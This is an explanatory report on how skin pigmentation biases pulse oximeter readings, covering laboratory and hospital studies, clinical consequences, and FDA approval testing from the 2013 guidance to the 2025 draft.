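Pologe and colleagues first tested the idea without skin, by pumping human blood through artificial fingers at eight oxygen levels. They put a glass slide in the path of the light, either clear or coated with a nail polish that absorbs red light much as melanin does. The polish shifted the center wavelength of the LED's red light by about 7 nanometers. With the polish, a conventional oximeter read too high, and the error grew as oxygen fell. A prototype that used lasers, whose red light spans less than 1 nanometer, gave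 the same readings with either slide.

The researchers then tested 18 volunteers, nine with skin in the three lightest shades on the Monk scale and nine in the three darkest, while lowering the oxygen in the air they breathed. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each device read above the blood measurement.

| Device | Light source | Light skin | Dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
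| Masimo Rad-97 | LED | 2.27 | 3.07 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N | LED | 1.03 | 3.25 | 2.22 |
| Prototype | Laser | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

This fits the theory, but each group had only nine people, and four of the five authors worked for Zynex Monitoring Solutions, which owns the prototype. Pigment can't explain all of the laser's advantage, because the Rad-97 also read more than 2 points too high in light-skinned volunteers, and its readings were equally scattered in both groups. The researchers also left out readings taken when the pulse in the finger was weak, as it often is in very ill patients.

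An experiment on pigs also avoided differences between individuals, by comparing dark and pale patches of skin on the same animal. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, placed a sensor on each patch of two Hampshire pigs, so that both sensors measured the same blood at the same moment. They lowered the pigs' oxygen saturation from 100 to about 70 percent and took arterial samples along the way. As oxygen fell, $R$ changed less under dark skin than under pale skin because of a difference in the pulsing part of the red signal. The infrared signal was largely unaffected. When $R$ changes too little, an oximeter understates the fall in oxygen, which is the pattern doctors find in patients.

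However, the experiment produced only six usable trials. Its sensors also measured light reflected from the skin, while most finger clips measure light passing through the finger. The team set the LEDs to the same brightness on both patches, so a weaker signal from the dark skin may have contributed to the result.

### How much is optics and how much is calibration?

Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of people in a typical calibration group are light-skinned. They argue that recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would only move the error to other people. Suppose an oximeter reads 2 points higher through dark skin than through light skin when the true saturation is 88 percent.

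| Volunteers used for calibration | Reading, light skin | Reading, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| All light-skinned | 88 | 90 |
| Half and half | 87 | 89 |
| All dark-skinned | 86 | 88 |

The optics produce the 2-point difference, and the calibration determines who gets the accurate reading. The choice of calibration curve matters because a reading that is too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen, while one that is too low usually leads to another check or unneeded oxygen. But no single curve can be accurate for everyone, just as no single confidence threshold gives equal miss rates to groups whose detection scores differ.

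Researchers disagree about how much of the optical error comes from the LEDs. Pologe and colleagues call the wide band of red light the root cause. In *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025) simulated light traveling through skin at exactly one red and one infrared wavelength, so melanin could not shift the color of either. $R$ still fell as melanin increased. The standard calculation assumes that light scatters and travels through tissue the same way in everyone, which Chan and colleagues suspect is false. If they are right, replacing the LEDs with lasers would reduce the error but not remove it.

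The simulation is weak evidence about finger clips, though, because it modeled a reflective probe whose light source and detector sat a fraction of a millimeter apart. Its error was also far larger than the few percentage points researchers find in patients, reaching 46.67 percent at the extremes when Chan and colleagues calibrated the simulated oximeter on the lightest skin.

The direction of the error is well established, as is its growth at low oxygen levels. Its size is harder to determine because it varies between devices and depends on where the light enters the finger. In people with dark skin, the finger is often much darker just behind the nail than under it, so a longer finger or a slightly different clip can change how much melanin the light passes through.

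### Low oxygen behind a reassuring reading

Researchers had reported since the 1980s that skin pigment could affect oximeters, but the problem attracted wide attention only in late 2020, when University of Michigan physicians led by Michael Sjoding published a short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings taken within 10 minutes of an arterial blood sample. One set of records covered patients receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital between January and July 2020, and the other covered intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

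The physicians looked at readings between 92 and 96 percent, which would reassure most clinicians, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88 percent.

| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed them (11.4 against 3.6 percent).

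These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. They differ from miss rates, which are the share of patients with low oxygen whom the oximeter failed to identify, because they also depend on how common low oxygen is. If Black patients in these hospitals had low oxygen more often, a larger share of their reassuring readings would have been wrong even if the oximeter worked equally well for everyone.

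The physicians also calculated a figure that doesn't directly depend on this: the probability that an oximeter gives a lower reading to a patient whose saturation is below 88 percent than to one whose saturation is higher. At Michigan, it was 84 percent for Black patients and 89 percent for White patients, where chance would give 50 percent. The oximeters therefore worked less well for Black patients, though this difference is less striking than the threefold one in the table.

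A patient's oxygen level can change within 10 minutes, so some apparent errors in the records may be real changes. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, criticizes Sjoding's team and nearly all the studies that followed for pooling oximeters from several manufacturers and then drawing conclusions about oximeters in general.

Later studies found the same pattern but usually a smaller difference. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, combined 15 studies with 732,505 pairs of measurements from 207,464 hospital patients. Occult hypoxemia affected 9.5 percent of Black patients and 6.4 percent of White patients. Comparing the groups within each study, they estimated that it was 1.67 times as common in Black patients (confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90). When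 they counted readings instead of patients, the ratio was 2.31. Patients of Asian, Latino, Indigenous, multiracial or other backgrounds had 1.39 times the prevalence of White patients. They rated the certainty of these findings as moderate because all the studies relied on records that often lacked details such as the oximeter model.

The problem extends beyond adults in intensive care. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxemia in 9.6 percent of readings from Black patients and 5.8 percent of those from White patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a similar difference on general wards in the US veterans' health system. It also tested the common safeguard of checking the oximeter against one blood sample and trusting it afterwards. If the two agreed, a later normal reading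 was fairly reliable for White patients but less so for Black patients.

### Why a point or two matters

A small average error can move many readings across a cutoff. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 88 percent and a nurse intervenes if the reading is below 92. The readings scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the oximeter reads $b$ points too high on average, the probability that it misses the patient is

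$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{92 - 88 - b}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no bias, a reading must be 4 points too high, or two standard deviations, to cause a miss, and this happens 2.3 percent of the time. If the oximeter reads 2 points too high on average, a further 2 points are enough, and this happens 15.9 percent of the time. The bias makes misses about seven times as common.

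| Average error | Missed, spread of 2 points | Missed, spread of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.6 points | 4.5% | 12.9% |
| 1.5 points | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| 2 points | 15.9% | 25.2% |

The last column shows that spread matters too. An unbiased oximeter with a spread of 3 points misses almost as many patients as one that reads 1.5 points too high with a spread of 2 points.

In hospital records, readings from Black patients have both a larger average error and more scatter. In the recent studies that Parr and colleagues pooled, oximeters read an average of 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80 points. Benner and colleagues calculated from these figures that when an oximeter reads 94, true saturation is below 88 14 percent of the time for Black patients and 7 percent of the time for White patients.

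The same formula can separate the effect of average error from the effect of scatter. If White patients had the larger average error but their scatter stayed the same, their figure would rise from 7 to about 10 percent. If they had only the greater scatter, it would rise to about 11 percent. Removing the difference in average error would therefore leave much of the gap. Melanin may cause some of the extra scatter, because it is unevenly distributed in the skin and a slight movement of the clip can change how much of it the light passes through. But illness, poor circulation and delays between measurements also scatter the readings.

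### Five oximeters for use at home

The most careful clinical test so far avoids several weaknesses of the hospital records. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to people with COVID-19 for use at home.

The researchers studied 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. The patients already had a tube in an artery from which staff regularly drew blood. Before a routine blood sample, a member of staff put two of the five models on fingers of the same hand, let the readings settle, wrote them down and immediately drew the blood. This produced 11,018 pairs of measurements. Clinicians used a separate oximeter to guide treatment.

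The researchers calculated each patient's individual typology angle (ITA) from four instrument readings of the back of the hand. They deliberately recruited more people with darker skin, so 305 patients were classed as "brown" and 150 as "dark". They used a statistical model to compare a typical dark-skinned patient (ITA of −44 degrees) with a typical light-skinned patient (ITA of 46 degrees).

At the same true saturation, all five oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for the dark-skinned patient. All five models read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. Dark skin therefore made readings more accurate at high saturation and less accurate at low saturation, where an error is most dangerous.

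The NHS advised people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94 or below and to go to an emergency department at 92 or below. Martin and colleagues calculated how often an oximeter showed more than 94 when the true saturation was 92 or lower. Someone at home who got such a reading would have had no reason under this advice to seek help, even though their true saturation was low enough for an emergency department visit.

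| Cases missed | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate among the five models | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Highest rate among the five models | 26.9% | 62.2% |

Depending on the oximeter model, the miss rate for dark skin was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher than for light skin, or 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. The best model for dark-skinned patients missed 7.6 percent of their cases, a far smaller share than the worst model missed among light-skinned patients. A health service could therefore protect dark-skinned patients much better by choosing among existing models, although the models with the fewest misses also tended to give more false alarms.

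Dark-skinned patients had fewer false alarms on all five models, as would be expected if higher readings acted like a lower alarm setting. Raising the cutoff could not fully fix the problem, because the oximeters also tended to be worse overall at distinguishing low from acceptable oxygen in darker skin.

The usual measure of accuracy, the accuracy root mean square (ARMS), is the square root of the average squared error. It showed no consistent pattern by skin tone, because random scatter contributes much more to it than a shift of about 1 point does.

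The results may not apply exactly to people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, and earlier research suggests that poor circulation worsens the effect of skin tone. Only 16 percent of the blood samples showed a saturation of 92 percent or lower, and so few were below 88 percent that the estimates of occult hypoxemia were imprecise. Martin and colleagues also did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

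### Delayed treatment

COVID-19 was a fairly clear test of whether misreadings change treatment, because doctors used oxygen saturation to decide who should get drugs such as dexamethasone.

*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* examined the records of 24,504 people hospitalized with COVID-19. Parr and colleagues counted a patient as having an unrecognized need for treatment if the oximeter showed more than 94 percent when the true saturation was below 94. After adjusting for other differences, they reported that the odds of this were 46 percent higher for Black patients and 18 percent higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

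The researchers followed 8,635 patients who did not appear to need treatment immediately on admission. At any given time, those with an unrecognized need were about 10 percent less likely to start treatment than the others. Their odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high, though the confidence interval ranged from 1.4 to 4.2.

A smaller study of one US health system, which Parr and colleagues also reviewed, estimated the delay. Among patients with unrecognized low oxygen, doctors identified Black patients as eligible for treatment at a 29 percent lower rate than White patients. Among those whom doctors eventually identified, the median wait was about two hours longer for Black and Asian patients than for White and Hispanic patients. These delays are estimates because the study used a statistical model to predict when each patient's true saturation had fallen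 to 94 percent.

In the larger study, an overestimate had similar consequences for patients of every race. But if overestimates happen more often to Black patients, Black patients as a group suffer more from them.

### Organ failure and death

Several studies have found that patients with occult hypoxemia fare worse. The largest that Parr and colleagues reviewed covered 87,971 patients in 215 US hospitals. Patients with and without occult hypoxemia had similar organ dysfunction scores when the blood sample was taken, but those with it went on to have higher scores and were more likely to die in the hospital. This was true for every racial group. In a study of 26,603 patients at three medical centers, occult hypoxemia was associated with about three times the odds of death among surgical patients and 1.36 times the odds among those in intensive care.

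These are associations, and oximeter errors probably don't fully explain them. Patients with occult hypoxemia have a true saturation below 88 percent, which is dangerous whatever the oximeter shows, while most patients in the comparison group had enough oxygen. The difference in deaths therefore combines the effect of low oxygen with the effect of nobody noticing it. Poor circulation could also produce the association, since it makes readings less accurate and is a sign of severe illness. A fairer comparison would match patients with the same true saturation whose oximeters gave different readings.

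The COVID-19 study also found no increase in hospital deaths among patients whose need for treatment went unrecognized. Their odds of dying were 0.84 times those of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain. Parr and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to conclude firmly whether occult hypoxemia harms some racial groups more than others.

The case that misreadings delay treatment is stronger than the case that they cause deaths. If a hospital gives a drug only below a certain saturation, a reading falsely above that level will delay the drug unless something else alerts the doctor. The number of resulting deaths depends on how long the delay lasts and how much the treatment helps, and these studies didn't establish either.

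### Sleep apnea

People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly while asleep. Many sleep clinics judge its severity by counting these episodes, but they count shallow breathing only if oxygen saturation then drops by at least 4 percentage points. If an oximeter overestimates saturation more as oxygen falls, it makes the drop look smaller. For example, if saturation falls from 95% to 90% but the oximeter shows 95% and then 91.5%, it records a drop of 3.5 points, and the clinic doesn't count the episode. A constant overestimate wouldn't change the measured drop.

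Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They used sleep recordings from two large US studies and identified breathing events from airflow alone. The share of these events that met the 4-point rule was 21 percent lower for Black than for White participants in one study and 20 percent lower in the other. When the researchers scored the events by changes in heart rate instead, they found no comparable difference. The heart rate score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death among Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores showed no significant association.

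This is what we would expect from the pig experiment, but it isn't direct proof. The researchers compared oximeter readings with airflow and heart rate rather than with blood samples, and grouped people by race rather than skin tone. How far oxygen falls during a pause in breathing also depends on body weight and lung volume, which may differ between the groups.

An earlier study, *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025), seems to disagree. It compared the 4-point rule with a looser one that requires a drop of 3 points or a brief awakening. But both rules rely at least partly on the oximeter, so comparing them could miss an error that affects both. The question affects patients financially because Medicare and many other US insurers accept only the 4-point rule.

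### Race as a stand-in for skin tone

Almost all the hospital studies compared patients by race because records rarely include skin tone. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, show how poorly race and skin tone can match. Of 100 intensive care patients in Brazil, 79 identified as White and 6 as Black. A color-measuring instrument classed the skin on the backs of their hands as "brown" in 55 patients and "dark" in 10.

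Using race as a stand-in for skin tone can distort the results in either direction. People with light and dark skin are in the same racial group, which makes the effect of skin tone look smaller. But race is also related to which hospital treats a patient, how ill they are on arrival and which oximeter the hospital owns. Barros and colleagues argue that patients in poorly funded hospitals tend to be sicker and have worse circulation, which makes readings less accurate. If those hospitals treat more Black patients, the records will show a racial difference in accuracy that melanin did not cause.

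Barros and colleagues found no statistically detectable effect of skin tone in their own patients, but their sample was too small to detect a difference of 1 or 2 points or to rule one out, so the result does not contradict the NHS study. For two of the three oximeters they tested, the estimated difference between dark and light skin, measured on the hand, was about 2 points, larger than any difference Martin and colleagues found. However, each patient supplied only one reading per device, and the confidence intervals ran from zero or slightly below to nearly 5 points.

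### Why not correct the reading by race?

Parr and colleagues note that fixed corrections based on skin tone have a controversial history and may not work well, because too many other factors affect a reading. Subtracting a point or two from every Black patient's reading would be the simplest correction, but it would be even cruder because it would make the same adjustment for people with very different skin.

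In the NHS results, the five models misread dark skin by different amounts, so no single correction would suit them all. They also read too low at high saturations, where subtracting another point would make the reading worse and might lead to unneeded oxygen. Relying on recorded race would correct light-skinned patients recorded as Black for an error the oximeter had not made, and would miss dark-skinned patients recorded as White. Subtracting a constant also would not reduce the scatter in readings. For sleep apnea, Azarbarzin similarly rejects separate diagnostic thresholds by race and wants measurements that are accurate for everyone.

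Until better devices are available, clinicians can check arterial blood more often when a patient's symptoms don't fit the reading. Martin and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. Another proposal is to raise the target oxygen range for all patients from 92–96 to 94–98 percent. This would catch more hidden cases of low oxygen without classifying patients by skin tone, but more patients would receive oxygen they don't need, and too much oxygen can be harmful.

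### Software and lasers

Software could correct for the skin itself instead of race. Chan and colleagues added the amount of melanin, $m$, to the calibration curve:

$$\text{SpO2} = aR^2 + (b + c_1 m^2)R + c$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $c_1$ come from fitting the curve to simulated measurements. The fitted curve reduced the largest error from 46.67 to 3.21 percent, but the researchers evaluated it on the same simulated data they used to fit it and did not test it on patients.

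It also requires an estimate of melanin accurate to within 5 percent, which will be hard to achieve in a hospital. Barros and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.23) between skin tone on the back of the hand and on the finger pad, so melanin would have to be measured where the light enters. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier correction based on ITA that reduced errors for people with darker skin but increased them for others.

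Lasers would avoid the need to measure skin tone. Benner and colleagues estimated how much they might help by extrapolating from the difference between Black and White patients to a hypothetical patient with no melanin, whose readings should resemble those from a single-wavelength device. By this calculation, occult hypoxemia would fall from 5.4 to 0.9 percent among Black patients and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent among White patients. White patients would benefit too because their skin also contains melanin.

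These figures are probably too optimistic. The calculation draws a straight line through only two points and attributes the whole difference between Black and White patients to melanin, although illness, circulation and hospital equipment may account for some of it. Manufacturers would also have to keep the lasers from overheating the skin. The prototype that Pologe and colleagues tested is still investigational. A larger trial that included patients with poor circulation, run by researchers with no stake in the product, would better show how much of the error lasers can remove.

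## Why did approval testing pass biased oximeters, and what is asked of them now?

In 2013, the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least ten healthy volunteers and pool everyone's errors into one figure. Only two of the ten needed to have dark skin, and an oximeter could read almost five percentage points too high in both of them and still pass. In January 2025, the agency drafted a stricter test with at least 150 volunteers and a limit on differences between skin tones. It had not finalized the draft by late November 2026, so its 2013 advice was still in effect.

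### Warnings before 2013

The first reports that oximeters performed worse in people with darker skin are nearly 40 years old, according to Michael Lipnick, a professor of anesthesia at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and colleagues. They wrote this in an early 2025 *JAMA* critique of the FDA's new draft. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces most of the critique.

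In 2005, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus published a laboratory study of skin pigmentation and oximeter accuracy at low oxygen saturation. The FDA still cites it as evidence that the accuracy of some oximeters differs between people with light and dark skin, especially when oxygen is low. In 2007, the same researchers reported that dark skin made oximeters less accurate at low saturation.

In July of that year, the FDA released draft oximeter guidance to replace a 1992 document, but it didn't finalize the guidance until March 2013. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, says clinicians' reports of false readings prompted the agency to ask for volunteers with dark skin.

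### The 2013 test

A company that wants to sell a medical oximeter in the United States usually files a 510(k) notification. The company must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. Clearance is less demanding than the formal approval the FDA requires for the riskiest devices.

In its 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended that companies support this claim with an accuracy study on ten or more healthy people of varying age and sex, with at least 200 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15 percent of the group if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented." The accuracy root mean square (ARMS) over saturations from 70 to 100 percent should be no more than 3.0 percent for sensors that shine light through the finger, and no more than 3.5 percent for ear clips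 and sensors that measure reflected light.

The FDA didn't define "darkly pigmented," so each company could decide who counted. It also set no error limit for the darker-skinned volunteers as a group. Companies were supposed to submit error plots for each volunteer, so a reviewer might have noticed if two people's readings ran high. But fingers differ in many ways, and two volunteers are too few to tell whether skin tone was the reason.

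### How a biased oximeter passes

Suppose an oximeter is accurate on average in light-skinned volunteers and reads $b$ points too high in dark-skinned ones, who supply a share $p$ of the measurements. If readings in both groups scatter with a standard deviation of $s$, the pooled result is

$$A_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{s^2 + p\,b^2}$$

If an oximeter reads 2 points high on the 15 percent of volunteers with dark skin, and the scatter is 2 points, the pooled ARMS is $\sqrt{4 + 0.15 \times 4}$, or about 2.1. For the dark-skinned volunteers alone, it is $\sqrt{4 + 4}$, or about 2.8. Both figures are below the limit of 3. The table shows the effect of larger errors on dark skin.

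| Error on dark skin | ARMS, everyone | ARMS, dark-skinned volunteers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 points | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 points | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 points | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 points | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 6 points | 3.1 | 6.3 |

The pooled figure doesn't exceed 3 points until the error on dark skin is almost 6 points. With an error of 5 points, a nurse who intervenes when the reading is below 92 percent would miss 69 percent of dark-skinned patients whose true saturation is 88 percent, compared with 2.3 percent of light-skinned ones.

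Applying the same limit separately to dark-skinned volunteers would catch the larger errors but not the 2-point error, which is enough to make misses about seven times as common. ARMS combines scatter and bias, so a device with little scatter can pass with more bias. With a scatter of 1 point, an oximeter could read 2.8 points high in every dark-skinned volunteer and still meet a separate limit of 3.

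The test also averaged over oxygen levels. Suppose the error on dark skin is 4 points when saturation is in the 70s, 2 points in the 80s and zero above 90, and a third of the measurements fall in each range. If 15 percent of the volunteers have dark skin and the scatter is 2 points, the pooled ARMS is 2.2.

None of these invented oximeters would have looked unusual. In its 2023 discussion paper, the FDA put the typical ARMS of recently cleared devices at 2 to 3 percent. At 3 percent, about 95 percent of readings fall within 6 points of the blood measurement, so the blood measurement for a reading of 92 could easily be anywhere from 86 to 98. An extra point or two of error for some people is hard to see when this much error is allowed for everyone.

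### Other ways around the problem

The predicate system could carry a bias from one generation of oximeters to the next. If the older device reads 2 points high on dark skin and the new one does too, the two are equivalent. The 2013 guidance's sample table for comparing a new device with its predicate had rows for the intended patients, the place on the body and the alarms, but none for skin tone. A company that built an already cleared oximeter into its own monitor did not need a new accuracy study. It only had to cite the earlier clearances and show that its monitor displayed the numbers correctly.

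Companies could also ignore the advice on skin tone, because FDA guidance is not binding. Few manufacturers had followed it, according to an analysis by Ferryman and colleagues reported in Sleep Review. *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy*, from the nursing leaders' association AONL, describes a separate research letter that found "low but improving uptake" of reporting on volunteers' diversity in the public summaries of cleared devices. Poor reporting doesn't prove that companies left out dark-skinned volunteers, since a summary can omit people who took part, but it does mean that hospitals had no way to check.

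Healthy volunteers are also easier to measure than patients. Lipnick and colleagues write that testers commonly warm volunteers' hands, which increases blood flow and strengthens the signal. Some data suggest that warming can even hide differences in oximeter performance between skin tones.

Oximeters are much less accurate in hospitals than in laboratory tests. In the recent patient studies that Parr and colleagues pooled, the average errors and standard deviations correspond to an ARMS of about 3.8 for White patients and 4.6 for Black patients. Both exceed the limit of 3, although delays between the oximeter reading and the blood sample explain some of the error. Barros and colleagues found that two of three oximeters did not meet the 2013 criteria in intensive care patients in Brazil, even though staff took the measurements for research.

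### From a safety notice to a new test

After the Michigan physicians published their letter in December 2020, the FDA took four years to propose a new test. Its first step was the safety notice of February 19, 2021, which listed skin pigmentation as one cause of inaccurate readings, along with poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. In the notice, the FDA told doctors and patients to be careful but asked nothing of manufacturers.

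In 2022, the agency funded two hospital studies that measured skin pigmentation directly, one with UCSF on adults and one with Stanford University on children. In November, it convened an advisory panel of outside experts. The panel concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin, which put those patients at greater risk, and that other factors, such as poor circulation, explained part of the difference. It recommended adopting a standard way to assess skin pigmentation and lowering the limit for ARMS. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, summarizes the panel's advice as a call for more accurate devices.

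In November 2023, the FDA published the discussion paper and asked for comments on a new way of testing. In February 2024, a second panel broadly agreed with the approach. Others had already acted by then, and Lipnick and colleagues mention lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers, as well as state legislation to prevent insurers from denying coverage because of an oximeter reading.

The draft guidance came out on January 7, 2025. The table compares its main test with the one from 2013.

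| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of measurements | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Skin tone | Two people or 15% with dark skin, whichever is more | At least 25% in each of three groups: Monk shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 |
| How to assess skin | Not specified | By eye on the Monk scale and with a color-measuring instrument |
| Limit on overall error | ARMS of 3.0%, or 3.5% for some sensors | ARMS below 3% for all sensors, with statistical confidence |
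| Limit on difference between skin tones | None | Below 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, below 1.5 points above 85% |

Testers assign participants to the three skin tone groups by the skin tone of their forehead. At least half of the darkest group should also have a forehead individual typology angle (ITA) of minus 50 degrees or lower, which indicates very dark skin. Each group should be at least 40 percent male and 40 percent female. Testers should also measure ITA just behind the nail, where the light enters the finger, because the forehead is a poor guide to skin tone there.

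Each volunteer should supply about 20 to 24 pairs of measurements. At least 30 percent of all pairs should come from each skin tone group, and at least 30 percent from each third of the saturation range. The saturation requirement prevents a company from collecting most of its data at high saturations, where oximeters perform best.

Volunteers whose data went into the calibration curve should not take part in the test, just as a detector should be tested on images that were not used to train it. Companies should also count everyone who enrolls and report incomplete pairs, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient readings.

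### How strict are the new limits?

The draft sets three criteria for an oximeter. The first is the overall ARMS. The second is the difference in average error between any two of the three Monk groups. The third is the difference in average error predicted from the data for a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor, such as from 50 to minus 50 degrees.

The company has to show each of these with 95 percent confidence, so an estimate just under the limit isn't enough. If the estimated difference above 85 percent saturation is 1.2 points but the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 1.6, the oximeter fails. The 2022 panel's proposal to lower the ARMS limit had some effect. The FDA kept the limit at 3 percent but added the confidence requirement and removed the easier limit for ear clips and reflective sensors. Lipnick and colleagues expect that many devices that passed with an ARMS of 2.5 to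 3 percent would now fail.

The invented oximeter that reads 2 points high on dark skin at every saturation would pass the first criterion but fail the other two, because 2 points is more than 1.5. Real errors tend to grow as oxygen falls. An oximeter that reads 1 point higher on dark skin above 85 percent saturation and 3 points higher below it could meet all three criteria if the measurements were precise enough.

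There is a reasonable case for the looser limit at low saturations. If a patient's true saturation is 80 percent and the oximeter shows 83, a nurse will still see an emergency. A 1-point error at 91 percent is more likely to change what the nurse does.

But even a difference within the stricter limit can affect who gets help. For the five home oximeters that Martin and colleagues tested, the difference between dark and light skin works out at about 0.7 to 1.7 points per 100 degrees of ITA. The model with the smallest difference could pass the draft's limit, yet all five missed low oxygen at least 2.3 times as often in patients with dark skin. The comparison with the draft's limit is rough, because the researchers tested patients rather than healthy volunteers and measured skin on the back of the hand. Martin and colleagues write that the draft goes "some way" toward solving the problems they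 found.

### Labels and older devices

If an oximeter meets the criteria, the FDA wants a prominent statement on the package that tests found it to "perform comparably across groups of individuals with a wide variety of skin tones." For prescription devices, the FDA also wants the company to print the average error for each of the three skin tone groups, with confidence intervals. This would let a hospital choose, among the oximeters that pass, the one with the smallest difference in error between groups.

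Every package insert should warn that skin pigmentation can affect readings, especially at very low oxygen levels, and that a trend may be more informative than a single reading. These warnings leave some of the interpretation to the user, and someone at home who knows that a reading may be wrong still doesn't know by how much.

Hospitals already own many oximeters that manufacturers tested under the old guidance. The FDA recommends that manufacturers collect new data on these devices and submit the data in a new 510(k). The devices would have to meet only the two criteria on skin tone, and manufacturers could use data from ordinary patient care instead of a laboratory study. If a manufacturer changes only the label, the agency generally intends to finish its review within 30 days.

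This route is quick, but a company that expects bad results has little reason to use it. The draft sets no date by which older devices must pass or leave the market. The FDA plans to publish a list of oximeters whose labels carry the new statement, but a device could be missing from the list either because it failed or because nobody tested it.

The draft also doesn't cover oximeters sold for general wellness, sports or aviation. The FDA doesn't review these before they go on sale, although they can look much like medical ones. Lipnick and colleagues point out that home caregivers and people in places with few medical resources often come across cheap oximeters without clearance. The researchers suggest printing the clearance date on the device itself, with a QR code that links to its test results. The draft calls only for a statement on the package that the device is for medical purposes.

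A wellness oximeter can still influence medical decisions. The FDA's example is one that sends its readings to separate software that warns of sleep apnea. In that case, the agency says its recommendations may inform the review of the oximeter function, but it doesn't ask for the full test.

### Objections to the draft

Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement but worry about its side effects. Bickler, who led the 2005 study, and Lipnick discuss both points in the JAMA interview *New FDA Pulse Oximetry Guidance* (2025).

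Their main concern is cost. Few laboratories can run studies of 150 people, so only one or two manufacturers may be able to complete them soon. Smaller companies might leave the market, and large ones might test new models instead of old ones, which would push hospitals into expensive upgrades. If prices rose, some patients might have no oximeter, which could be worse than having a biased one.

These are predictions, and parts of the draft would reduce the cost. Companies may test sensors of similar design as a group, and may run an adaptive study, adjusting the number of volunteers as results come in. Lipnick and colleagues want the FDA to explain the adaptive option better and state the smallest acceptable sample. That seems sensible, since it takes fewer volunteers to establish the same result for a precise oximeter than for an erratic one.

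They also found a gap in the skin tone quotas. Only a quarter of the volunteers must be in the darkest Monk group, and only half of those must have very dark skin according to the instrument. A study could therefore meet the quotas with 12.5 percent of volunteers measured as having very dark skin, which is less than the 15 percent with dark skin that the FDA asked for in 2013. In a study of 150, that is still 19 people instead of two, and the 2013 quota had no objective definition of dark skin. Setting ITA ranges for all three groups would easily close the gap, which currently lets a tester who wants an easier study count volunteers as darker than they are.

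The objection about warm hands is harder to answer. Under the draft, companies would have to disclose how strong the volunteers' pulse signals were, but could still warm the volunteers' hands. An oximeter could pass on warm hands and do worse on a patient in shock with cold fingers. Lipnick and colleagues don't think trials on patients are the solution, because stable patients with low oxygen are rare in well-equipped hospitals. They would rather make the conditions in laboratory studies more like those in hospitals.

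The draft also recommends excluding volunteers whose skin tone is uneven on the forehead or at the sensor. This makes it easier to assign people to groups, but uneven pigment is one possible reason readings scatter more in dark skin. Leaving these people out could make an oximeter look more consistent than it will be in use.

Lipnick and colleagues question the limits of 3.5 and 1.5 points, which rest largely on assumptions and preliminary data from one or two oximeters. They recommend caution even with devices on the FDA's planned list.

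### Where the draft stands

The document, which the FDA still marks "Not for implementation," will replace the 2013 guidance only when it is final. Even then, its recommendations will not be binding, although Lipnick and colleagues note that companies that ignore them may be open to lawsuits.

The FDA plans its guidance by fiscal year, which starts in October. Its device center's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeters only among documents "under construction," below two lists of priorities. The oximeter guidance has since moved up one level. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on October 2 that finalizing it was on the second-tier list for fiscal 2027, behind a first tier that includes guidance on AI-enabled devices. The FDA took comments on these priorities until November 30.

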